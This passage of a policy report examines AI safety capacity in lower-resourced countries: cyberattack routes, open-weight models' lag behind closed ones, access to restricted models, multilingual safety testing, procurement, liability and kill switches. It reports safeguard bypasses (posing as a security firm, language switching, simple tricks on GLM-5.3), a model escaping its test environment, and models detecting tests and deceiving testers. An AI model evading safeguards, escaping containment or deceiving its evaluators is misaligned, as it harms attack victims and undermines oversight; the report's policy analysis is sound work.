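A second attack a few weeks later better supports the weak-country argument. The attackers hid their code in an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes. The code spread into the networks of multinational companies, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. Better security at one small Ukrainian supplier might have protected companies around the world. But the supplier needed ordinary cybersecurity, and an AI safety institute in Kyiv would have had no reason to examine accounting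 software.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists three AI attacks from 2025 and 2026 that followed different paths. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported the first large espionage campaign run almost entirely by AI. In July 2026, in an incident that began at OpenAI, a model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face. By mid-August suspected Chinese hackers had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country.

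Anthropic's case is the best documented. The company said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that a small number of the break-ins succeeded. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for a security firm. Anthropic noticed the activity, banned the accounts and warned the organisations affected. The developer took the decisive action, and the attackers' country has plenty of capability. None of the three cases shows an AI attack passing through a poorly defended country to reach another.

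AI makes this route more dangerous, mainly by lowering the cost. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, estimates that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. That would cost $5,000 to $10,000 on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations. It would cost about a fifth as much on other leading models, and $50 to $100 on the cheapest.

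These estimates may be too high. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of test runs of the same length at roughly $85 on Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being open-weight models. The difference may come from discounts that providers give on text a model has already processed. DeepSeek's model also got less far in the simulated attack, so an attacker would achieve less with the cheaper run.

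Slow updates are a particular weakness. Mozilla publishes the code of a Firefox security fix before the finished update reaches users, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 used this approach to produce working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim. Mozilla can shorten the delay before an update comes out, but whoever maintains the computers controls when it is installed. A ministry that installs updates every six months gives attackers far more time than one that installs them overnight.

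Many poorer countries are badly prepared for this. FinDev Gateway (2026) cites the International Monetary Fund's finding that financial cybersecurity rules in emerging and developing economies are often inadequate, and expects models like Mythos to put these countries further behind. Aldasoro and colleagues add that a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. They count almost 20 newly published critical software flaws a day from April to mid-May 2026, up from about ten a day in 2022 to 2025. Some of that increase may reflect more software and more people looking for flaws.

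Most of this evidence supports spending on cybersecurity for local protection. A bank in Malawi that installs security updates protects its own customers first. It also protects people abroad if attackers would otherwise have used its computers or its connections to other banks. The benefit abroad is hard to measure because an attacker who loses one hijacked machine can usually find or rent another.

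### Open-weight models and the six-month lag

Someone can misuse an open-weight model by downloading it, removing whatever safeguards it has, and running it on their own or rented computers. After that, a government can act only by finding the person or stopping the attack at the victim's end.

Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, estimated on 16 October how long it takes for dangerous abilities to become downloadable. They used an index of performance on cybersecurity tests from Epoch AI, the research group where they work. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place it between two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models in October scored 171.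 They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

AISI's July estimate was shorter than Epoch's, at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Part of the difference arises because AISI compares release dates, while Epoch counts back from October, when GLM-5.3 was already about two months old. GLM-5.3's lag would be nearer five months if counted by release dates. CAISI found the earlier GLM-5.2 similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it.

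Later tests suggest that the gap has stayed about the same while downloadable models have become more dangerous. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November, did about as well as a restricted Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest network, and Kimi refused none of the tasks. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42.

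Controls at the source that bind only American companies therefore delay criminals' access to an ability by around half a year. Safeguards on a closed model still matter during that time, and they matter longer for abilities that open models have not reached. But a rule meant to keep an ability from criminals permanently would have to cover Chinese developers too. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights because the model was so good at hacking, but only for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

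Those two weeks seem to have achieved little. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple tricks got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, while the same tricks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their finding fits with outside tests of related models. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

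The lag is useful only if people fix their systems before open models catch up. Suppose a hospital needs nine months to replace a vulnerable records system after a closed model shows that it can break into such systems. If open models catch up in eight months, people using them could break in for one month before the system is replaced. If they catch up in five and a half, that period grows to three and a half months. The nine months are invented, but the two lags are the midpoints of AISI's older and newer ranges. Replacing the system a month sooner would reduce the exposure as much as a month's extra lag. AISI tested only hacking, so its ranges don't show how quickly open models catch up in biology.

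There is much less evidence of actual misuse. In one of the clearest cases, Ukraine's national computer emergency team reported in July 2025 that malicious software was targeting government officials. The software used an open-weight Chinese model, Qwen 2.5-Coder, to write commands, which it then ran to collect files. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to hackers from Russian military intelligence. The software reached the model through an online service, whose host could have cut off access, but hackers could avoid that risk by running the model on a private server.

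Better capability in the target country helped here, because Ukraine's own computer security staff found the software during their usual work and warned others. More capability in Russia would have changed nothing if the hackers worked for the state. The case for helping weakly governed countries depends on a different kind of offender, a criminal who downloads a model in a country where police cannot investigate and attacks people abroad. Such criminals probably exist, but nobody has shown that they are a large share of the people who misuse open models.

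The harm may also be growing faster than it is being documented. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a run of critical software flaws, nicknamed "Black October", as the moment the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Lambert also notes that emergency teams were strained but working on repairs, which might mean the system was coping. A wave of discovered flaws is a warning of future attacks, but it gives little indication of which countries the attackers will use.

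### Which defenders got the restricted models

The months before open models catch up are most valuable to defenders who can use the best closed models. Access to Mythos Preview depended heavily on where defenders were. Anthropic first gave it to 12 named partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations, according to Chatham House. The US government and the UK's AISI also had access. Chatham House described the rest of the world as excluded, although Anthropic had recently offered access to the EU.

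Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would get the model. Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) names 14 of the countries, citing a Financial Times report. Eight are in Europe, and the other six are Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and India. None of the 14 is in Africa or Latin America, and India is the only one that is not a high-income country.

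About ten days later, even close American allies lost access. The US government used its export control powers to block Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had an invitation to join the defensive programme but learned it would no longer get access, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. Two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, said they still had access to Mythos Preview.

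About a fortnight after the block began, Washington let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). It lifted the remaining curbs after about three weeks, according to iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*. The episode showed foreign governments that they can suddenly lose a defence built on an American model, whatever they have agreed with the company. Security leaders complained at the time that the limits put defenders at a disadvantage, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

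OpenAI has been more open to individual defenders. It gave the European Commission access to its GPT-5.5-Cyber model and let verified security specialists apply for it. In November it offered a stronger successor, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, through a similar programme. A security team in a poorer country may find it harder to pass the checks or pay for the model, though this is a guess.

Lacking access to Mythos matters less for a country that uses the same software as everyone else. If Microsoft or Mozilla uses Mythos to find a flaw and then repairs it, a clinic in Lesotho gets the repair with its next update. Anthropic chose many of the new partners for this reason, and it estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Its first partners found over 10,000 serious flaws. Giving the model to the companies that maintain widely used software may reduce global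 risk more than giving it to every government.

No American company will scan software that only one country uses, such as Lesotho's tax system or its benefits database. Such software can still matter abroad, as the 2017 attack through a Ukrainian accounting program showed. A national team with a capable model could look for flaws in these systems. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them, so the team would also need programmers to repair what it found.

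Open-weight models have partly solved the access problem. Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in these models had made the debate over Mythos moot, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders as well as attackers. Any government can now download a model close to the one the first Glasswing partners had in April. Attackers can download it too, so the excluded countries never got a head start on them.

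### Incidents that others learn of too late

A fault or attack can do more damage if other countries hear of it late. To warn them, somebody has to notice it, understand that it could happen elsewhere, decide to tell others and reach people who can act. Any of these steps can be delayed. A company may wait until it has finished its investigation, a ministry may stay quiet to avoid embarrassment, and a state without specialists may never realise that anything happened.

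Anthropic's espionage case gives a rough measure of how long governments can wait to learn about an attack. The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and told the affected organisations and the authorities before publishing its account on 13 November. Other governments had to wait about two months for that account, a delay only Anthropic could have shortened. In the meantime, their own agencies could have missed the same kind of attack.

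Open-weight releases have a similar problem. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment 22 days later. By then anyone who wanted the model could have downloaded it. CAISI is one of the best-equipped testing bodies in the world, so more testers in other countries would not have provided an earlier warning unless Z.ai had given them access to the model before the release.

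Public databases are slower still. The OECD's incident monitor draws on news articles. Its entry *Anthropic's Mythos AI Raises Cybersecurity and Governance Concerns in US and UK* (2026) classes the story as a hazard, meaning a plausible future harm, and gives an explanation written by AI. Such entries are useful for counting incidents and hazards, but a bank that must decide the same night whether to disconnect a system needs a direct call from someone who knows the answer.

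Most African governments may not get that call because they are still outside the international network. Wiaterek and colleagues object to this exclusion. Membership may not be enough, though. Chatham House describes the network as loose and not designed for political action, and wants its members to use it to share information about threats and send response teams across borders during a crisis. Aldasoro and colleagues also want secure channels, common terms and legal protection for those who share information.

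A warning would mostly protect the country that received it, if someone there could act on it. The argument about global risk concerns the reverse case, in which a country with weak capability fails to notice an incident that then harms others. There seems to be no documented AI example of this, but that is limited evidence against the argument, because an incident that nobody noticed would leave no record. The closest parallel is SARS, though the authorities knew about that outbreak and kept it quiet, which better laboratories would not have prevented.

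### Moving development to countries with lax rules

A company that wanted to avoid safety rules would need to find a country without them, rent or build a data centre there, move its data and perhaps some staff, and then sell the model to customers elsewhere. The plan often fails at the last step. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to general-purpose models sold in the EU wherever the developer trained them.

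There is little sign that AI companies choose sites for their lax safety rules. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If having no AI law attracted data centres, the many countries without one should have more than a share of the remaining 18 percent. Money, chips, electricity and customers explain the pattern better. Regulation may still play a role, though, because American federal rules on AI safety are light.

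California is a slightly better test. In September 2025 it passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters there, but the law added little to what they were already doing, so it gave them little reason to leave.

The best documented case in 2025 of developers moving work across a border to avoid a rule involved chips. In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase, to train a model on about 300 rented servers. The servers contained Nvidia chips that American security rules kept out of China. The case shows that developers will cross a border when a rule denies them something they badly need, but not that they look for places with weak safety testing.

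Malaysia's ability to act mattered here. In July 2025 it began requiring permits to export or transship advanced American chips, a rule that takes customs officers and company records to enforce. An evaluation team could not have determined from the finished model where its developer had trained it.

For decades, economists have looked for a similar effect with pollution, called the "pollution haven" effect, in which factories move to countries with weak environmental rules. Many early studies found little effect, partly because pollution control was a small share of most firms' costs and heavy industry is difficult to move. Later studies found a moderate effect. In 2008, Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor showed that the American industries whose pollution-control costs rose most also had the largest relative rise in net imports from Mexico and Canada.

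Some industries moved much more. When the United States tightened its limit on airborne lead in 2009, exports of used batteries to Mexico rose sharply and Mexican recycling plants expanded. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen found that babies born within two miles of those plants then had worse health at birth than babies born slightly farther away. Recycling moved because the rule was expensive to obey, batteries are easy to ship, and Mexican plants could do the same job.

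Today's AI safety rules have little in common with that rule. Suppose, hypothetically, that testing and paperwork cost a developer $50 million a year. That would be less than 1 percent of the $7 billion of hardware in xAI's Colossus in early 2025, too little to justify leaving a site with a good power supply. Training is easier to move than a steel mill if a company rents its chips, but most countries don't have enough chips to rent.

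A strict limit would give developers more reason to move abroad. If the United States banned large training runs, as Scher and colleagues propose, a developer that stayed would lose its main business, and a country with spare power and a stock of chips could host it instead. That country would then need inspectors who could find out what ran in its data centres, and a government willing to shut the project down. No country with frontier developers has imposed such a limit for long enough to show whether companies would leave.

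## What a country without frontier developers can test and demand

The government of a country without frontier developers can test the models its residents use and decide whether companies may sell them there, but it cannot inspect a training run or forbid a release. How much a test reveals depends largely on how much of the model the developer lets the testers see. Finding a fault protects people only if someone then fixes it, blocks the model or warns users.

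### Levels of access to a model

| Access | What testers can find out | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Public account | Whether the model gives dangerous answers to typical questions | People who know the language and the subject |
| Ordinary programming access | How often it does so, and how this varies between languages | The same people, a programmer and a small budget |
| Extended programming access | What the model can do without its safeguards, and how well the safeguards hold | Specialists in fields such as hacking or biology, and secure computers |
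| Weights | What happens inside the model when it answers | Machine-learning researchers and specialised chips |
| Internal records | What the developer knew, and what went wrong for other customers | Investigators, lawyers and the legal power to demand documents |

A nurse who speaks Tigrinya can use a public account to look for bad medical advice in a model's answers without any budget. The work is slow, though, and the company may change the model halfway through. Ordinary programming access lets software send thousands of questions to one named version of a model and store the answers. If each question and its answer totaled 1,000 tokens and the developer charged $15 per million tokens, 6,300 answers would cost about $95.

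Reading the answers takes more time. The international network of testing bodies ran a multilingual test in 2025 with a full set of 699 questions, so testing two models in one language produced about 1,400 answers. At two minutes each, a native speaker would need 47 hours to read them.

Extended access means the developer gives testers something ordinary customers don't get, such as a model before its release or a version without safeguards. When an ordinary model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, testers can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer. They could find out by testing a version without safeguards, but they would need biologists to judge its answers. Few developers would give such a version to a team with poorly secured computers.

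Testers who have the weights can study a model's internal activity. The UN's scientific panel recommends such methods because models can detect tests and deceive the people running them, according to Naliaka's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them* (2026). For open-weight models, the main cost is chips. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) ran each of four Korean models on two to eight Nvidia H100s for *ROK-FORTRESS*, a joint project of the American data company Scale AI and South Korea's AI safety institute. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, buying that many would cost roughly $60,000 to $250,000. Renting them for a few days would cost far less, but the largest open-weight models need more chips.

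Reviewing a developer's internal records takes very little computing power. These records include test results, notes on training data and incident logs, and an investigator could use them to find out whether the developer knew about a fault before customers complained.

Ordinary API access is enough to answer most questions about local protection. A health ministry can measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice without knowing how it works internally. Testing for the gravest global risks requires access before release, which a small state is unlikely to get.

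### Taking part without being in charge

A government can contribute to a test that it could not have run itself. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) sets out a framework for telling how much control the participants have, called PAAI for power, access, adequacy and independence. Power includes design authority, the right to decide what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, control over the computers, data, money and model access that the test depends on. Access covers the terms on which testers get these resources and for how long. Adequacy is whether the test is rigorous enough and suits the place it is meant to describe. Testers are independent if they can choose a target, run and repeat the test, and publish the results without needing approval from a developer or whoever supplies the computers.

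Adan and colleagues applied this to African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. Twelve of more than 200 candidates met their criteria, and three researchers classified each one from public documents. In four of the twelve, outside institutions controlled the infrastructure and all or most of the design. One of these was a Spanish-led study that used ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries, but no African institution designed the study or did the analysis. Five projects had African designers who used other people's infrastructure or ran no models at all. In the remaining three, Africans designed the work and controlled at least part of the infrastructure.

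Only two projects earned the top rating for independence. Sunbird AI in Uganda tested speech recognition using about 20 hours of grant-funded time on high-end chips. A South African team tested software that judges the sentiment of text, mostly on university hardware. Both projects show that independent evaluation can be cheap, but neither examined a frontier model for dangerous behaviour.

The ratings depend partly on definitions, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge. They treat the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so a team without its own infrastructure could hardly score well. They also count a charity's grant as money the team controls, but free computing credits from a cloud company as only partly under the team's control. This is reasonable because a company can withdraw credits from a team whose findings it dislikes. But grants end too, and all twelve projects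 ran on temporary resources.

The framework is more revealing about the network's joint tests, three of which have been published. The first, a pilot in November 2024, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, reading and general knowledge, according to the Korea AI Safety Institute. The second, in February 2025, compared safeguards in ten languages and had a separate part on cybersecurity. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*.

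Kenya's role grew between the second joint test and the third. In 2025 its staff first judged answers in Kiswahili (Swahili), and later wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But no public document shows Kenya running a model in either test. Other institutes ran its tasks and scored the results with their own software, which was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No public document shows Canada, a far richer country, running models in the joint tests either, so low income can't be the whole explanation. Both countries may have agreed to a division of labour.

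Adan and colleagues conclude that more resources on the same terms would not give Kenya control, and they want each participant to get direct access to the models and lead part of the test. That seems right for the third test. They rate Kenya's independence in the multilingual test as zero, which looks too harsh in hindsight because Singapore put the questions and testing software online and both models were open-weight. A Kenyan team with a rented server could repeat the Kiswahili part today. Adan and colleagues report that Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate. As far as public records show, it lacks dedicated computing power, which is one of the cheaper things to fix.

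### Safeguards in low-resource languages

If testers in more countries find faults that developers miss, the evidence should be clearest in languages that developers rarely check. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies. In the best known, from 2023, researchers got harmful answers from GPT-4 for 79 percent of their requests in low-resource languages and less than 15 percent in widely used ones. The 79 percent counts a request as successful if any one of several languages worked; Zulu alone worked about half the time. Another early study found that harmful answers were about three times as likely in low-resource languages.

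The GPT-4 result is weaker evidence for testing in more countries than it seems, because researchers at Brown University in the United States found the problem with translation software and without a South African testing team. A native speaker might have found more problems or judged the answers better.

The network's multilingual test shows more clearly what native speakers add. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, says Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the test, with help from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, using people and machines, and had native speakers check them. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual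 property, violent crime, other crime and attempts to override a model's safeguards, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore ran them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and people at each institute judged whether the answers were acceptable.

On average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's were acceptable. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, and no language trailed English by more than about 10 to 15 percent. Safeguards were weakest against deliberate attempts to override them. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of at least one model's answers to such attempts were acceptable. On privacy, one model's answers were acceptable about 14 percent less often in English than in its best language.

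These results are for old models and come from a single run with few people checking the answers. The test is also less useful because the published report calls the two models Model A and Model B and doesn't reveal which is which. In Kiswahili, they differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories, so it would matter a great deal to a Kenyan ministry which one it bought.

The more lasting finding is that an AI judge can miss harmful answers that human readers catch. The institutes also had another AI model mark every answer, and its verdicts differed from the human readers' on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers, 15.0 percent of the Telugu ones and 10.6 percent of the Mandarin ones. Most often, the answer opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information anyway, and the AI judge accepted it because of the warning. A developer that relies on automatic marking could miss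 such answers in dozens of languages.

People who know the local law can also correct the test. Canada's evaluators judged the Cantonese answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was supposed to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was legal. The UN panel recommends test sets that native speakers help to build, according to UNIN. Borrowing test sets from developers is getting harder because developers increasingly keep them private, as Naliaka reports from the panel's July findings.

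### The gap has narrowed

Newer results show a much smaller gap between languages. Lee and colleagues reran MultiJail, a multilingual safety test, on 13 models and collected 81,900 answers. In the test's low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese), 24.5 percent of the answers were unsafe, compared with 22.2 percent in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese.

Three open-weight models account for nearly all of that difference. Unsafe answers were more common in the low-resource languages by 17.4 percentage points for Llama 3.1-8B, 9.4 for EXAONE 3.5-7.8B and 8.8 for Mistral Large 3. The first two are small models from 2024, although Lee and colleagues describe all 13 models as releases from 2025 and 2026. Without these three, the average gap is about zero. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, unsafe answers were very slightly less common in the low-resource languages. Lee and colleagues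 report a gap of 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro, although they also write that every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had a gap of less than one point.

Their main experiment supports the same conclusion. They wrote or adapted 1,235 harmful requests about subjects such as weapons, terrorism and fraud, and had experts translate them into Korean. In some versions they also replaced American places and institutions with Korean ones. Fourteen models scored about 10 points lower in Korean than in English on a 100-point scale of how much harmful detail they revealed.

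That doesn't prove that the models are safer for Koreans. Many of the requests used tricks that experts had first written for English, and those tricks may work less well in translation. When Lee and colleagues removed the tricks and asked directly, the closed models remained slightly safer in Korean, but the open-weight ones became less safe in Korean than in English. The AI judges also agreed with people less often about the Korean answers, which were about half as long as the English ones.

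The claim that switching to a less common language gets around a leading closed model's safeguards seems mostly out of date, at least for languages as large as Swahili and Bengali. This may not hold for Tigrinya, which has a small fraction of their speakers. Lemofouet and colleagues find that African languages have fewer safety tests than other multilingual regions, so a gap in safeguards could persist there unmeasured. Agents are another open question, since a model that refuses to discuss a fraud in Swahili may still carry out a step of one when it has tools.

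Some faults have little to do with refusing dangerous requests. One of the studies in the review found that GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave answers in Hausa that recommended toxic local products as safe for people. Hausa is one of the main languages of northern Nigeria. A tester in California could translate the answer but might not recognise the product or know that people there use it. Faults like this are the best reason for local testing, which mostly protects local people.

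### Who benefits from a repair

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) points out that anyone with translation tools can exploit a weakness in one language. Repairing it in a closed model therefore protects people everywhere, provided the developer acts on the report. Developers sometimes do act on reports from governments. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI, the American testing body, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Under some conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day. The UK's institute sent more than a dozen reports about OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and some of these led to repairs. But these are two of the best-equipped testing bodies in the world, and both had access that ordinary customers don't get. A report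 from a team OpenAI doesn't know might wait longer for a response.

Repairs to language weaknesses are harder to trace. The gap between languages shrank from 2023 to 2026, after researchers had published many papers about it, which developers probably read. But developers also trained their models on more text in more languages, which might have closed much of the gap anyway. There is no good evidence on how much of the improvement came from testers in lower-resourced states.

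Such repairs may also be less valuable to the rest of the world than they were in 2023. If an open-weight model can already do what a criminal wants, fixing a vulnerability in a closed model mostly leads the criminal to use the open-weight model instead.

If the faulty model is open-weight, only people who install the new version get the repair. The Hausa fault would then be harder to deal with than in a closed service, because clinics or shops may be running old copies that nobody knows about.

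Countries don't always have to wait for the developer, because a deployer can add a filter that checks users' questions and the model's answers and blocks the harmful ones. A Singaporean government team built one, LionGuard 2, that recognises harmful content in Singlish, the local mixture of English with Chinese, Malay and other languages. Lemofouet and colleagues report that it did better than commercial filters across 17 tests. Another team in the review trained a filter on only 1,000 examples and found that it beat larger ones. Such filters protect only the users of the service that runs them, so an attacker abroad can still use the same model without one.

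Adapting a model locally can also create faults that no foreign developer will look for. According to Xinhua, the UN panel's November brief suggests that countries can adapt open models to their languages at modest cost, using rented computing power and local data. But one study in the review found that training a model on a new language can weaken its safeguards even if all the new text is harmless. A ministry that trains a model on Tigrinya therefore has to retest the safeguards itself, because no one else has its version of the model.

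### Buying, suing and switching off

A government that finds a fault may have to force someone to act. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados wants a "kill switch" as a condition of buying AI. She also agreed at the Bridgetown summit that an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, according to allAfrica. These are proposals, but governments without frontier developers have already used some similar powers.

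A ministry doesn't need a new law to set conditions in a purchasing contract. It can require the company to allow testing in local languages, give notice before changing the model, report incidents, and let the ministry stop the service at any time. Chile's public purchasing agency, ChileCompra, has standard tender terms for AI projects, and these terms cover matters such as privacy, transparency and discrimination. Terms like these work best with suppliers that build a system for the buyer. A frontier developer sells the same model to millions of customers and may refuse to change its contract for one ministry.

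A small country has little bargaining power with developers. Barbados has about 280,000 people, roughly 0.003 percent of the world's population, so a developer would hardly notice losing the whole country. Several governments buying together on common terms would have more influence, and a large customer such as a bank or a telecoms company could insist on the same terms. Even then, the terms would cover only what the buyers pay for, so they would not protect people who use a free chatbot on their phones.

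Liability lets courts respond to harm that no test predicted. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because the chatbot on its website had given him wrong information about a discount. The airline had argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. The company that uses the chatbot usually pays, as it did here, because customers deal with that company and it has assets in the country.

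Making a foreign developer pay is harder. If an AI agent built in California stole from a bank in Bridgetown, the bank would have to prove whose agent it was and win in court. If the developer owned nothing in Barbados, the bank would also need an American court to enforce the judgment. The European Union has more power over developers because they want to sell there. Its revised product liability law covers software, including AI, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it. But only individuals can claim under it, so a bank would have to use other laws.

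Governments have blocked AI services several times. Italy has no leading frontier developer, but its data protection authority stopped ChatGPT from serving Italians at the end of March 2023. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after explaining more clearly how it used personal data, adding an age check and letting Europeans object to the use of their data in training. The dispute was about privacy rather than dangerous abilities, but the regulator got changes that also benefited people in other countries, without having special access to the model.

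In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked xAI's chatbot Grok because people were using it to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. Within days the company restricted such image editing for users everywhere, and both countries later restored access. Regulators in Britain and the EU were also pressing the company at the time, so the two bans may have contributed little to the change. Neither government needed an evaluation laboratory to discover the problem, because the pictures were public.

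Many users can get around a block on a model with a VPN, and a block has no effect on copies of open-weight models. Blocking a model in an emergency could also create a second emergency if, for example, a hospital's records system depends on that model. A government that wants Mottley's switch therefore needs a list of the services that use each model and a plan for running them without it. A small AI safety team could make that list, which requires no computing power.

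Mottley's switch would also be much weaker than the one some American politicians want. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test, US lawmakers proposed a power to order companies to turn off AI tools that threaten the public, according to Nation News' *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). The United States could use that power to turn off a model at its source, which would protect people everywhere. Barbados could only stop Barbadians from using the model, which would not prevent an agent abroad from attacking a Barbadian bank, since no one in Barbados would have bought that agent as a service.

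Small states could get more out of all these powers if they shared the testing. The network's joint tests have shown that one institute can run models for many countries while native speakers elsewhere judge the answers. Small states have also shared regulators, as five in the Caribbean have done with a common telecommunications authority since 2000. A regional AI testing body could examine a model once, in all the region's languages, and each government could use the results in its own contracts and courts. Wiaterek and colleagues' African task force and Orembo's regional institute would be similar, but both are still proposals.

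If several governments agreed in advance to suspend a service when the shared testers found a serious fault, a developer could lose a whole region's customers rather than one country's. But the governments may disagree about when to act. A fault in a Swahili medical chatbot is urgent in Tanzania but irrelevant in Senegal, and a government that depends heavily on the service may not want to join a suspension. They would also have to settle beforehand who decides and how quickly, because a faulty chatbot will keep answering callers while they confer.

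## How capacity-building programmes are designed and paid for

Donors who want to build AI safety capability usually pay for one of six things, from a few days' training for officials to a permanent institute. In each case, the capability lasts only if people the donor doesn't control help maintain it afterwards.

| Design | What the money buys | What has to happen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Short course | Teachers, travel and a few days of officials' time | Officials stay in jobs where they use what they learned |
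| Fellowship or secondment | Months of practice beside experienced testers | They return to a post that pays for this work |
| National institute | Salaries, computers and an office | The government takes over the costs and acts on the findings |
| Regional institute | Specialists whom several countries share | Member governments keep paying and agree on what to test |
| Shared computing power | Chips, electricity and engineers | Testers get time on the machines, and someone replaces old chips |
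| Local-language test set | Native speakers and experts who write and check questions | Someone runs it on each new model and keeps it secret |

### Courses and fellowships

Short courses reach the most people per dollar. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched its AI Skills Coalition in January 2025 and aimed to train more than 10,000 people that year, mostly online. China promised in 2024 to hold ten AI training courses and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025.

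But officials change jobs, and many return from training to jobs that have little to do with AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a course trains 40 officials, half have jobs where they can use the training, and a fifth of those leave each year. After three years, about ten would still be using it. That could still be a good result if the course taught something simple. A few days may be enough to teach purchasing officers which testing and shut-off terms to demand in a contract, but learning to test an AI agent takes longer.

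A fellowship gives one person much more practice. The Global AI Safety Fellowship, which the non-profit Impact Academy opened to applicants worldwide in late 2024, offered up to $30,000 for placements of up to six months at places such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Afterwards, fellows from lower-resourced states have difficulty finding similar work at home. Such jobs hardly exist in the 30 African countries where one index found no sign of work on AI safety. A secondment reduces this risk because officials keep their posts at home while they spend some months at a foreign testing body. However, the foreign body has to provide a supervisor and perhaps arrange a security clearance.

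### National and regional institutes

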